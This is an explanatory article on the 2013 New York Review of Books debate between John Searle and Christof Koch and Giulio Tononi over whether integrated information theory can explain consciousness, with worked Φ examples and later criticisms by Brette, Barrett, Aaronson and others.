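# Searle versus Koch and Tononi on integrated information theory (New York Review of Books, 2013)

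## What was the exchange, and what did each side already believe?

In early 2013 the philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued in The New York Review of Books about whether information can explain consciousness. Their subject was integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi first published in 2004. According to IIT, consciousness is identical to a certain kind of causal structure, which a physical system has for itself whether or not anyone studies it. Searle denied that a theory built on information could succeed, because he held that the information in an unconscious thing exists only for the conscious people who interpret it.

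Searle opened the exchange in the issue of 10 January 2013 with "Can Information Theory Explain Consciousness?", a review of Koch's *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist* (2012). He argued that information cannot explain consciousness, because information depends on an observer and consciousness does not. Koch and Tononi replied in the issue of 7 March with a letter, "Can a Photodiode Be Conscious?", claiming that IIT uses a new notion of information, which measures what makes a difference to the system itself. Searle answered in the same issue that this kind of information depends on an observer too, and that even if it did not, nobody had explained why a system that has it should feel anything.

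Koch and Tononi accused Searle of judging the book before he had thought enough about it, and Searle concluded that IIT did not yet look like "a serious scientific proposal". Yet the two sides started from similar views. Koch and Tononi replied that their theory starts from the premise Searle himself defends, that experience is real and does not exist merely for an onlooker. They disagreed about later steps in the argument, where Searle had held his position for at least twenty years.

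### Searle's biological naturalism

Searle called his view biological naturalism. He held that neurobiological processes cause consciousness and that consciousness is itself a feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water although no single molecule is liquid. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described this position in The New York Review of Books in March 1993, in a review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle rejected dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are two kinds of substance or property. He also rejected materialist theories that reduce a pain to a pattern of behaviour or a program running in the brain, because they leave out how the pain feels.

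Nagel accepted most of Searle's criticism but doubted his positive view. He argued that anyone who knows how water molecules roll around on one another can see why water must be liquid, but that no knowledge of neurons gives a comparable insight into why their firing should feel like something. Searle granted the difference and attributed it to the limits of what humans can conceive. In 2013 he asked why integrated information should feel like anything, although he could not answer the same question about neurons. He had argued in a 1997 reply in The New York Review of Books that, with brains, the causal link is a known fact. A general anaesthetic or a blow to the head interferes with the brain processes and the patient loses consciousness, which returns when the processes resume.

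Searle's argument against information relies mostly on two distinctions. The first is about how a thing exists. A pain exists only as somebody's pain, so Searle calls it ontologically subjective, whereas a mountain needs nobody to experience it and is ontologically objective. The second is about whether a thing depends on how people regard it. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, though the paper would still exist if they stopped. Searle calls money observer-relative and mountains observer-independent. In the January review, excerpted in the blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* of 4 January 2013, he classed tectonic plates as observer-independent, and marriage, property and "articles in the NYRB" as observer-relative.

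Something can be subjective without being relative to an observer. Pain, for example, exists only for the person who has it, but it hurts that person whatever anyone else thinks. In the review, Searle therefore calls consciousness in general "ontologically subjective" but says its "existence is observer-independent".

Searle also separated both distinctions from the everyday sense of "subjective", in which a claim rests on taste or prejudice. A doctor can establish as a plain fact that a patient is in pain, even though only the patient feels the pain. Searle therefore saw no obstacle in principle to a science of consciousness. Nagel found this part of the book "entirely convincing".

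### The case against information, 1992 and 1997

Searle thought that information outside a conscious mind, like money, depends on people to exist. On his view, marks and voltages carry information only for people who can read them. A theory that explains consciousness by information would therefore be circular, because the information requires someone who is already conscious.

Searle first used this reasoning against cognitive science, where many researchers took the brain to be a computer and the mind to be its program. His earlier Chinese room argument aimed to show that a system can follow rules for manipulating symbols without understanding them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that physics alone does not even determine whether an object is manipulating symbols. A physical state becomes computational when somebody gives it that role, so computational states "are assigned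 to the physics". If the brain is a computer, somebody has to be its user, and Searle accused his opponents of implicitly supplying one, a little interpreter inside the head.

The last two chapters of the book extend the attack to information. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Consciousness and Language*, a later collection of Searle's essays, the argument rests on a requirement that any causal explanation cite "real features of the real world". Observer-relative information does not meet this requirement. Searle could accept that such information, like money, is not an illusion. He needed to claim only that it cannot make a brain produce an experience, because it adds nothing to the physical facts except somebody's interpretation.

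In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) used the argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, whose book *The Conscious Mind* explores the idea that information has both a physical and an experiential side. Searle objected that Chalmers counted any physical "difference that makes a difference" as information, even rain hitting the ground, and that this led directly to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of matter. In the letters that followed, he added that tree rings are information about a tree's age only to someone able to interpret them. Chalmers replied on his website that objective criteria determine which information a system realises. He granted that everything carries some information, but argued that everything also has mass, and that this does not make mass an empty notion. He also protested that he had explored panpsychism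 without endorsing it.

Koch and Tononi's 2013 letter uses the phrase "differences that make a difference", nearly the same formula Searle had rejected sixteen years earlier, but adds that the difference is one "to a system from its intrinsic perspective". Their whole reply on this point depends on what this addition changes.

### Integrated information theory as of 2012

Tononi set out the theory in "An information integration theory of consciousness" (2004) and developed it in "Consciousness as Integrated Information: a Provisional Manifesto" (2008). He started from experience, whereas neuroscientists who study consciousness usually start from the brain and look for the activity that accompanies experience. In these papers, he described every experience as informative and unified, and inferred from this what a physical system must be like to have one.

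He called experience "informative" in the sense that each experience is what it is because it differs from an enormous number of others. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2008) gives an illustration from an article by Koch and Tononi. When the lights go out, a person sees darkness, which rules out seeing a red screen, a blue one, the Statue of Liberty or a child's piano recital. A photodiode, a simple light sensor with only two states in this example, also responds to the dark, but it rules out only one alternative.

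A large number of possible states is not enough for consciousness, however. The sensor chip of a digital camera contains perhaps a million photodiodes, which together can take an astronomical number of states, yet nobody supposes that the chip sees the picture. Tononi argued that the chip does not see because each photodiode works alone. If the chip were cut into a million pieces, each piece would respond to light as before. By contrast, a person's visual experience is unified, in that nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right half, or the shape of an apple without its colour.

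If experience has both features, Tononi reasoned, its physical basis must have them too. It must be able to take very many different states, and its parts must affect one another so strongly that it works as one thing. Integrated information, written Φ ("phi"), is his measure of the two together. It is the part of a system's information that is lost when one treats the system as separate parts. The camera chip as a whole loses nothing, so its Φ is zero. Tononi expected the loss to be very large for the cortex of someone awake. He also claimed that consciousness is integrated information, rather than something that merely accompanies it. In his theory, Φ gives the amount of consciousness, and the pattern of relations within the system gives its particular quality.

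The theory had some facts about the brain in its favour. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, yet damage to it leaves consciousness largely intact. Tononi could explain this by the cerebellum's organisation into modules that work almost independently. He could explain in a similar way why consciousness fades in dreamless sleep although neurons go on firing. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) treats such anatomical and physiological factors as a means of testing the theory. These tests were indirect, because they showed only that the theory fitted known facts. Koch and Tononi said in 2008 that Φ could so far be calculated only for very simple systems, and nobody had calculated it for a whole brain and compared the result with the person's experience.

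Tononi does not appeal to biology in his reasoning. He holds that any system with the right causal interactions is conscious, and that a very simple system is conscious to a very small degree, which is why photodiodes and protons came up in the dispute with Searle.

### Koch between Crick and Tononi

Koch had come to the study of consciousness through neurobiology. For many years he worked with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who spent the last part of his career on the subject. They looked for the neuronal correlates of consciousness, the smallest sets of neural events that suffice for particular experiences. One of Koch's favourite methods was binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows horizontal lines to one eye and vertical lines to the other, and the subject typically sees only one set at a time. Neurons whose activity follows what the subject sees, and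 not simply what reaches the eyes, are candidates for the correlate.

In *Consciousness*, Searle (2005) reviewed Koch's *The Quest for Consciousness* for the same magazine. He called it the best book by a neuroscientist that he had seen on the subject in the past few years, and wrote that he admired it "enormously". He objected to Koch's philosophy of perception, but he mainly doubted the research strategy. The subjects in these experiments are already conscious, so the results can explain how a conscious brain comes to see one thing or another, but may never explain how it came to be conscious. He called this the building-block approach and drew from it the unlikely prediction that if experimenters produced the correlate of red in an otherwise unconscious person, that person would have a sudden flash of red and then lapse back into unconsciousness. Searle preferred to ask how the brain creates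 a single, unified field of experience.

He also pointed out that Crick and Koch saw the project as having three stages: find the correlates, test whether they are causes, and build a theory of how the causes work. Koch's 2004 book covered only the first two. IIT was a candidate for the missing theory, and it begins from the unity of experience, which Searle had wanted at the centre. Koch had moved towards Searle on this point by 2012.

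Koch had moved away from Searle on another point. Searle expected the explanation of consciousness to come, at least initially, in terms of synapses, peptides and ion channels, with any broader principles following later. Koch now accepted a general principle from the outset, one that applied to brains and everything else.

Koch was publishing with Tononi by mid-2008, and in 2009 he presented the theory to readers of *Scientific American*. His 2012 book, *Consciousness*, mixes science with so much autobiography and reflection on religion that the reviewer Anthony Campbell found it difficult to make out a sustained argument. The book Searle reviewed was personal and popular, and Koch also declared himself a panpsychist in it, which matters for judging whether Searle misread IIT. In March, Searle turned to Tononi's 2008 paper for an exact statement of the theory, and he told his readers that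 he was assuming Koch and Tononi agreed completely.

### The debate that Searle missed

On 2 May 2013 the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) opened an online reading group ahead of its July conference, and ASSC's *Journal Club* (2013) began with the exchange. The organisers announced that Searle, Koch and Tononi would continue the debate at a conference roundtable moderated by Jennifer Goldman and Stuart Firestein. By 18 June Searle had cancelled, and the organisers did not say why. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who had just written about IIT for the *New Yorker*, replaced him at the session on 13 July.

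Searle returned to information and computers in The New York Review of Books in October 2014 with "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He died in September 2025.

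## Is the information in integrated information theory relative to an observer?

### The argument, the reply and the rejoinder

Searle made his main argument in the January review and restated it in his March reply in The New York Review of Books. The argument has the following steps.

1. A conscious state exists whether or not any observer attributes it to anyone.
2. Information exists in only two ways. Either it is the content of somebody's conscious state, as when Searle thinks that Obama is president, or a conscious person attributes it to an unconscious thing, as Searle attributes information to his computer.
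3. Information that is the content of a conscious state presupposes consciousness, so it cannot explain consciousness.
4. Information that a person attributes to a thing depends on that person, so it cannot make the thing itself conscious.
5. Therefore information cannot explain consciousness.

Koch and Tononi accepted premise 1 and agreed with Searle about ordinary information. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty and ignores what the signal means, and Koch and Tononi wrote that the meaning of such signals is "in the eye of the beholder". They rejected premise 2, saying that IIT uses a "novel, non-Shannonian notion of information", which measures differences that make a difference to a system "from its intrinsic perspective". If they are right, information can exist in a third way, as a fact about how a system's states affect one another,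 even if nobody reads those states.

Searle replied that integrated information has the same defect as any other information. He denied that the examples in Koch's book (personal computers, embedded processors, smartphones, protons and neutrons) contain any "intrinsic absolute information", and borrowed Koch and Tononi's own phrase to say that the information is "all in the eye of the beholder". This applies premise 2 to new cases. Searle did not examine how IIT defines information, or identify a step in the definition that requires an observer, so a reader who doubts the premise gets no new reason to accept it. He used the same two categories in a later reply to Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, contrasting the information in his own "conscious mind-brain" with the derivative kind in books, computers and temperature gauges.

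Koch and Tononi hardly argued this point better in their letter, since they called the information intrinsic without showing how. But a definition of that information had been in print for almost five years, and it is simple enough to try out.

### Two units that copy each other

In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) defined Φ for small networks whose units change state in discrete steps. A researcher sets the network to each of its possible states in turn, treating all of them as equally likely, and notes which ones lead to the network's present state. The more starting states this rules out, the more information the network generates by entering its present state. The researcher then cuts the network into parts and repeats the procedure for each part, replacing the inputs from the other parts with random noise. Φ is the information that the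 parts do not account for, measured at the cut where the parts depend on each other least.

In a system of two units, A and B, each unit is either on or off, and at every step each adopts the state the other has just had. If A is now on and B is off, then A must have been off and B on one step earlier. The present state therefore picks out one of four equally likely previous states, which amounts to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A's present state alone shows B's previous state but not A's own, so A by itself yields 0 bits about its own past, and so does B. The parts account for none of the 2 bits, so Φ is 2 bits.

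If the units are rewired so that each copies only itself, the pair's present state still fixes its previous one, so the whole again yields 2 bits. But A's present state alone now fixes A's previous state, which yields 1 bit, and the same is true of B. The parts together yield all 2 bits, so Φ is 0. The units are now two separate things that an observer happens to group together, like the pixels of a camera chip.

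This difference does not depend on anyone interpreting the units. The two pairs would still differ if people renamed "on" as "off", used the units to record votes, or forgot that they existed. Cutting all the wires between A and B would disrupt the swapping pair but not the self-copying pair. The measure also excludes much of what an observer could read into an object. Balduzzi and Tononi calculated that units firing at random generate no information, although an observer could use their flickering as a code.

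The example is a counterexample to premise 2 if "information" can be used in this sense. Searle could refuse to call this information and say that the two pairs differ only in their causal structure, which he never thought was observer-relative. But his argument would then fail against IIT, because IIT identifies consciousness with a causal structure, whatever one calls it. He would have to rely on his separate objection that nobody has explained why such a structure should feel like anything, which the arithmetic does not address.

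### Shannon information and intrinsic information

Calling the 2008 measure "non-Shannonian" is slightly misleading, because Balduzzi and Tononi understood information "in the classic sense of reduction of uncertainty" and calculated it with relative entropy, a standard tool of Shannon's theory. Their new step was to apply that tool to a system's effects on itself.

*Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) contrasts the two kinds of information. Shannon information requires only a correlation. If a third unit drives both A and B, then A carries Shannon information about B, although neither affects the other. Integrated information requires causes and effects, which researchers establish by setting A to a certain state and seeing whether the probabilities for B change. An engineer can also measure Shannon information between any source and any target,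 whereas the intrinsicality postulate of IIT 4.0 (2023) counts only the causal power that a system has over itself. The postulate is meant to match a feature of experience, that it exists for the one who has it.

The two measures also behave differently as a system grows. A second, independent channel adds to the Shannon information that an engineer can send, but adding an unconnected unit to an integrated system produces a set with zero integrated information. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* tests for integration by measuring how much a cut lowers the probability with which the system's present state specifies its cause and its effect, and uses the lower of the two results.

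The assumption that all states are equally likely also serves to make the information independent of any observer. Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that any other starting probabilities would depend on arbitrary information that some observer holds. The obvious alternative, using how often the system has actually been in each state, would require a complete record, and nobody could know that a record was complete because the system's behavior may change as soon as recording stops.

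Zaeemzadeh and Tononi sound much like Searle when they write about meaning. They note that a person can tell the time from a tree's shadow, but that the shadow does not encode the time for the tree, which is close to what Searle said about tree rings in 1997. Unlike him, they claim that the meaning of an experience is the structure of causes and effects within the system, so nobody has to assign it. The two-unit example does not establish this, because it shows only that a quantity can exist without an interpreter and leaves open whether the quantity has anything to do with meaning. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, complain that the word "information" seems to have changed meaning between versions of IIT and that IIT 4.0 gives it no independent definition. They think it remains to be seen how far intrinsic information differs from the ordinary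 kind.

### The states a system could have been in

The neuroscientist Romain Brette identified a way an observer might enter the theory's definition of information. He described it in a 2022 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, "Does the present moment depend on the moments not lived?", and expanded on it in a blog post, *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*. In the post, he grants that a state is informative because it excludes alternatives. But he argues that uncertainty is relative to what somebody already knows, and a light sensor knows nothing. He concludes that the uncertainty belongs to the scientist who listed the possible states.

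Brette supports this with a thought experiment. Two physically identical sensors sit in boxes in the dark. An experimenter will later uncover one, but the other will never be uncovered. On Brette's reading of IIT, light is a possibility for only one of the sensors, so the theory assigns different consciousness to two identical things, which means consciousness is not intrinsic.

Larissa Albantakis, who works on IIT with Tononi, replied in the comments under the post. She wrote that IIT holds the surroundings fixed in their current state and considers only whether the system itself could change the state of its units. What the experimenter does later is irrelevant, so IIT treats the two sensors the same. She also denied that a system must know its alternatives, since an AND gate is an AND gate because of what it would do with each possible input, whether or not those inputs ever arrive. In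 *To be or to know?*, a commentary in the same journal, Albantakis (2022) makes the related point that calling experience informative means only that it is specific, and implies no "access" to the information.

Albantakis seems to be right about the boxes. She is also right that a fact about what would happen need not depend on an observer, since a glass is fragile even if nobody considers dropping it. But Brette's question about whose alternatives they are has turned out to matter to IIT's own theorists. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) consider a single unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can switch it on, watch it, switch it off, watch it again, and infer that it copies itself. Left alone, however, a unit that is on stays on. They conclude that the unit has no alternatives from its own perspective and cannot make a difference to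 itself.

They have changed the formula accordingly. To have integrated information, a system must now leave more than one outcome open and make one of them more likely than it would otherwise be. The formula measures both, and the system's integrated information cannot exceed the smaller amount. A fully deterministic system scores zero because it leaves only one outcome open. A single unit that usually keeps its state scores highest when it keeps it about 74 per cent of the time.

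The swapping pair, which had 2 bits in 2008, has none by this formula. Tononi and his colleagues now hold, in effect, that the experimenter supplied the four possibilities in that calculation. This is a real concession to critics like Brette, but it does not restore premise 2. If A and B sometimes failed to copy each other, the pair would have alternatives that no observer supplied, and its score would rise above zero. Mayner and colleagues add that alternatives can also come from the grain of the description, because many fine-grained states may count as one coarse state. The theory therefore needs a way to choose the grain that does not depend on the person describing the system.

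### The choice of grain

In the 2008 version of the swapping pair, Φ depends on the grain. Each unit returns to its original state after two steps. If someone records the pair only at every second step and takes the resulting table of transitions as its mechanism, each unit appears to repeat its own state. Φ calculated from that table is 0, although the wiring is the same.

| Pair and description | Whole | A alone | B alone | Φ |
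|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other, one step at a time | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each unit copies itself, one step at a time | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Each unit copies the other, two steps at a time | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Φ also depends on the choice of units. One can instead describe the swapping pair by whether A is on and whether A and B agree, two yes-or-no facts that also distinguish all four states. Swapping never changes whether A and B agree, so the present value of that fact alone determines its previous value, and Φ is 1 bit.

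This objection differs from Searle's. He held that the information exists only because an observer assigns a meaning to the system's states. The objection here is that the number depends on how someone describes the system, though nobody assigns its states any meaning. The measured length of a coastline similarly depends on the length of the ruler, but a coastline, unlike money, does not exist by agreement. An answer to Searle's objection may therefore not answer this one.

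Under IIT, the grain with the most integrated information is the real one. For the swapping pair, the one-step description of A and B gives 2 bits, more than either alternative. In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi left the choice of time step for later work. Koch and Tononi stated the rule in their 2013 letter, writing that only "local maxima" of integrated information exist, over "elements, spatial and temporal scales". They used it to limit panpsychism, and Searle did not discuss it in his rejoinder. The rule removes the describer's freedom to choose the grain, at least in principle. If one grain has the highest value, it has that value whether or not anyone can find it, as Barrett and Mediano accept.

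It is less clear why the highest value should determine what is real. IIT's theorists appeal to a "principle of maximal existence", the principle that what exists is what exists the most. This is a metaphysical assumption that no experiment on a pair of units could confirm. The principle also doesn't help if there is no highest value.

### Is Φ well defined?

The neuroscientist Adam Barrett has pressed this problem since shortly after the exchange. *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (Barrett 2014) lists Searle, David Gamez, Michael Beaton and Igor Aleksander among the critics who deny that IIT's measures are intrinsic. Barrett's own argument, unlike Searle's, is about the mathematics. The measures apply only to networks of separate units, so someone must first divide a real object into units. A light sensor treated as a switch has two states and therefore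 1 bit of information. But the electrons in its wire fluctuate among many states, and a description of the electromagnetic field around them would give a different number. Barrett nevertheless thought that intrinsic information exists. He proposed looking for a formula that applies to continuous fields and whose value, like other fundamental quantities in physics, does not vary with the observer's frame of reference.

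Barrett and Mediano (2019) identify three gaps in IIT 3.0 (2014). One is that its formula requires a distance between states but doesn't always determine which distance to use. For on/off units, one can count how many units differ. For units with graded states, several distances are reasonable, and IIT gives no reason to prefer one. IIT 4.0 uses a new measure, the "intrinsic difference". According to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, it is the only measure that satisfies the relevant postulates, which would mean the choice is no longer arbitrary.

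The equal starting probabilities leave another gap. They make sense for a finite list of states, but a neuron's membrane voltage varies continuously and has no exact upper or lower limit, so probability can't be spread evenly over its values. Dividing the voltage into ranges would help only if Φ stayed below some ceiling as the ranges became finer, and this is unproven. Without a ceiling, Φ could keep growing as the ranges shrink, as a coastline's measured length does when the ruler shrinks, and no set of ranges would give the greatest Φ.

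The remaining gap is that the formula requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone, which some descriptions do not supply. In Barrett and Mediano's example, a number goes up or down by one at random at each step, and the describer records only whether it is above a threshold. Whether it will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now, which the record omits. Since that distance has no limit, one cannot fill the gap by treating every distance as equally likely. IIT compares all grains to find the highest value, so one such grain is enough to leave Φ undefined.

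Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, repeat the objections about memory and continuous states against IIT 4.0. They argue that the formula yields no value for a brain because brain activity has memory at the grains scientists typically use to model it. They add that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system. The published calculations are for toy networks like the swapping pair, whose units are stipulated to be indivisible. Researchers who report Φ-like numbers from brain recordings have calculated substitutes, and in simulations the same change often raises one substitute and lowers another.

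IIT's defenders have a possible answer. Mayner and colleagues derive the transition probabilities of coarse units from those of the fine units that compose them. If nature has a lowest level, made of finitely many units without memory, this procedure would supply the missing probabilities at every coarser grain. Albantakis told Brette that IIT does assume "an ultimate set of degrees of freedom" and that, given this assumption, there is observer-independent causal information. She acknowledged that people may dispute this assumption. Barrett and colleagues do, because the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields evolving in continuous time.

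Their criticism gives Searle less support than Barrett's list of 2014 suggests. If the formula gives no value for a brain, a researcher who wants a number must choose a grain, and the number will partly reflect that choice. Koch and Tononi claimed in 2013 to have a "mathematically precise" theory, but they did not have one for real brains. Premise 2, however, rules out intrinsic information of any kind, under any formula, whereas Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a revised formula could succeed.

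## Does the theory make photodiodes and protons conscious, and would that refute it?

### What the photodiode needs

Tononi wrote in a 2008 paper that a photodiode, the two-state light sensor in his thought experiments, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Searle quoted the sentence in his March reply in The New York Review of Books and called it "stunning". He thought the claim looked like a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a theory by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion.

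This objection does not depend on Searle's argument about observers. Even a reader who accepts that the photodiode's information is intrinsic may find it absurd that a light sensor feels anything.

Within about a year, Tononi and his colleagues had changed the conditions. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out version 3.0 of IIT and compared two devices. In the first, a detector responds to light and signals an output unit. Nothing inside the device affects the detector, and the output unit affects nothing inside the device, so the device is unconscious. The second has a detector, D, and a "predictor", P. D has two light inputs and one input from P, and it switches on when at least two of the three are active. P switches on one step after D and then makes D easier to switch on again. Because D and P affect each other, this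 device is "minimally conscious", with a Φ of 1.

When exactly one light input is active, D switches on only if P was on, so D and P copy each other as units A and B did in the swapping pair. When both inputs are off, D stays off, and when both are on, D switches on, regardless of P. Since IIT holds a system's surroundings fixed at their current state, the device would seem to be conscious only when exactly one input is active. The formula that Mayner, Marshall and Tononi published in 2026 gives zero to a pair that never miscopies, so the device now needs some unreliability as well as feedback to score above zero.

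The experience IIT attributes to the photodiode is very thin. Oizumi and colleagues describe it roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this". It has nothing to do with light, since a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience. This is far less than seeing, even dimly. Still, the revisions do not remove what Searle found absurd, because two connected switches are hardly more plausible as a conscious being than one.

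### Panpsychism and the units of consciousness

Searle also objected that IIT leads to panpsychism. He wrote in January that consciousness "cannot spread over the universe like a thin veneer of jam", because there must be a point where one person's consciousness ends and another's begins. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Searle held in the review that consciousness "comes in units" and that a successful theory must explain why.

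Koch and Tononi replied that IIT does explain this. Its exclusion rule, which selects the grain with the most integrated information, also selects among overlapping systems, and only the system with the highest value is conscious. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people in a discussion affect one another, so the group has some integrated information. But each person's brain has far more, so the people are conscious and the group is not. Koch and Tononi said that the United States likewise contains many individual consciousnesses but "no superordinate US consciousness". The rule also allows each half of a brain to have its own consciousness if a surgeon cuts the connections between them.

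This directly answers the jam objection, but Searle still wrote that on Koch and Tononi's view "any system at all" with differentiated and integrated information is conscious. He also reported that they "claim not to be endorsing any version of panpsychism", when they had said only that they object to "certain kinds" of it.

Searle was right about Koch's book, though. On page 132, in the passages Searle quoted, Koch calls IIT "an elaborate version of panpsychism". He writes that "the entire cosmos is suffused with sentience", including the air, the soil and the bacteria in people's intestines. He gives protons and neutrons a little Φ because each consists of three quarks that nobody observes in isolation. In their letter, Koch and Tononi treated the idea of a universe "suffused with soul" as a worry that exclusion removes, but Koch had used nearly the same words in his book to state his own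 view.

The book and the letter are compatible if consciousness is everywhere but in separate pieces. The air in a room would then not be conscious as a whole, although its particles might be. Tononi made a similar distinction in 2008, when he wrote that a camera sensor "as such is completely unconscious" while allowing each photodiode its 1 bit.

In their 2026 assessment, Barrett and colleagues read IIT as implying that separate substrates of consciousness fill all of space and time without gaps, and that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one of them at any moment. Nearly all of these substrates have so little content that IIT's theorists call them "ontological dust". By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that rocks and grains of sand have no Φ and no consciousness. A rock as a whole can lack both even if its protons are conscious. All such claims are extrapolations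 from toy networks.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that this kind of panpsychism is not a problem for IIT. They argue that every account of consciousness looks implausible on inspection, including the standard materialist view that wholly unconscious matter somehow gives rise to experience. This argument works fairly well against Searle, who believed that unconscious neurons produce experience and could not say how. But it gives no reason to believe IIT. They also suggest that people who dislike the label could speak of "proto-consciousness" in the simplest systems. The new word makes a difference only if those systems feel nothing, and IIT would then need a threshold at which feeling begins, which it does not have.

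Under exclusion, the two-unit photodiode stops being conscious in its own right if an engineer wires it into a larger network that has more integrated information, even though D and P work as before. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this conflicts with IIT's claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues answer that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of any observer's point of view. On that reading there is no contradiction, because a property can depend on an object's surroundings without depending on an observer, as weight depends on which planet the object is on.

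### Aaronson's grids

Under IIT, Searle's photodiode would have only a trace of consciousness. In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the theory also makes some equally mindless devices more conscious than any human. His first example was a circuit for decoding Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors in data. Such circuits can be wired as expander graphs, networks in which each unit has only a few links but any cut through the middle breaks many links. Φ therefore grows with the size of the circuit, and a large enough circuit would have a higher Φ than a human brain.

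Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered a simpler case, a flat square grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so a cut down the middle breaks about 1,000 links. The number of broken links grows as the square root of the number of gates, and Aaronson estimates that Φ does too. In a line of gates, a cut breaks only one link, so Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

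Tononi defended the conscious grid by pointing out that people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He argued that a theory should be judged by facts, not common sense. Aaronson replied that researchers have not yet agreed on what "consciousness" means, and that they can fix its meaning only by starting from clear cases. If a new thermometer shows boiling water to be colder than ice, people replace the thermometer, because part of what they mean by "heat" is that boiling water has more of it than ice. The modern definition of heat as molecular motion was surprising, but it still implied that boiling water is hotter than ice. Aaronson considered people who are awake to be clear cases of consciousness, and rocks, walls and Reed-Solomon codes to be clear cases of its absence. He concluded that if a code has a higher Φ than a person, Φ measures something other than consciousness.

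The thermometer analogy does less damage to the theory's claim about photodiodes than to its claim about grids. Physics implies that even ice contains some heat, and nobody rejects physics for that. A trace of consciousness in a photodiode might be a similar surprise, whereas a grid more conscious than a person would be like ice hotter than boiling water. Aaronson would not accept the comparison for photodiodes, since he counts a rock as simply unconscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Tononi's behalf, which is that the meaning of "consciousness" does not settle whether grids are conscious, even if the meaning of "heat" may settle the case of ice. This seems right, but it means that nobody can check whether the grid is conscious, so the grid cannot count in the theory's favour either.

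Aaronson also accused Tononi of a double standard. Tononi counts IIT's prediction that the cerebellum is unconscious as a success, and he treats the prediction as largely uncontroversial. But people who remain conscious after losing their cerebellum show only that it contributes little to their consciousness. The cerebellum might have had a separate consciousness of its own. Aaronson argued that if neuroscientists may dismiss that possibility as far-fetched, critics may dismiss the conscious grid in the same way. This objection is harder to answer than the one about the thermometer, because IIT relies on the agreed cases about brains as evidence.

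Tononi also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid seem natural. Someone who looks at a blank wall is aware of many positions, which are left or right of each other, above or below, near or far. He argued that something physical must specify these relations, and that the causal relations in a grid have the right structure. Aaronson answered that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, yet according to IIT, a line of gates is not conscious.

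Barrett and colleagues use Tononi's idea to weaken the objection. They say a grid whose gates are all inactive would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, without objects or even a sense of time. They propose to describe consciousness by several quantities at once. The grid would then have a high average Φ but no variation and minimal complexity, so it would not be richly conscious. This helps with inactive grids, but Aaronson's gates were processing inputs. The proposal also gives up an important claim of IIT 4.0, that Φ is the amount of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the grids challenge the usefulness of Φ but not the whole theory.

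### Why should it feel like anything?

Searle called his last objection "the deepest". He asked why it should feel like anything to be a system with integrated information, even if Koch and Tononi could define that information without reference to an observer and detect it from the system's physics.

IIT's theorists answer that their theory starts from experience, so it does not have to derive feeling from neurons. IIT 4.0 lists six properties of experience, called axioms. Every experience exists, exists for itself, is specific and unified, and has definite borders and structure. Each axiom has a matching physical requirement, called a postulate, such as integration for unity. IIT identifies the experience with the structure of causes and effects that meets all the postulates. If the two are identical, no further process has to produce the feeling, but there still has to be a reason to believe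 the identity.

The axioms do not prove the theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tononi regards the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to the best explanation. Some philosophers would reject even the first step, from the existence of experience to its causal power, because they hold that experiences have causes but no effects. Others could accept all the postulates as conditions for consciousness without agreeing that consciousness consists only in meeting them.

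There are doubts about the axioms too. The philosopher Tim Bayne published a critique of the axiomatic approach in 2018, which Barrett and colleagues cite, though they do not contest the axioms themselves. They call exclusion a reasonable assumption, but say it is arguably the one axiom that is not obvious from introspection. Koch and Tononi's whole answer about the units of consciousness depends on exclusion. Aaronson added that he could find no derivation of Φ from the postulates, and asked why its formula kept changing if the postulates determined it.

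The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had put a similar question to Searle in a 2005 letter to The New York Review of Books. He asked Searle to imagine that researchers had found the brain activity that occurs with anxiety and confirmed that it causes anxiety. Harnad argued that they still could not explain why the activity is felt. If someone says that anxiety warns the organism to be careful, he wrote, one can ask why the signal had to be "felt, rather than merely transmitted".

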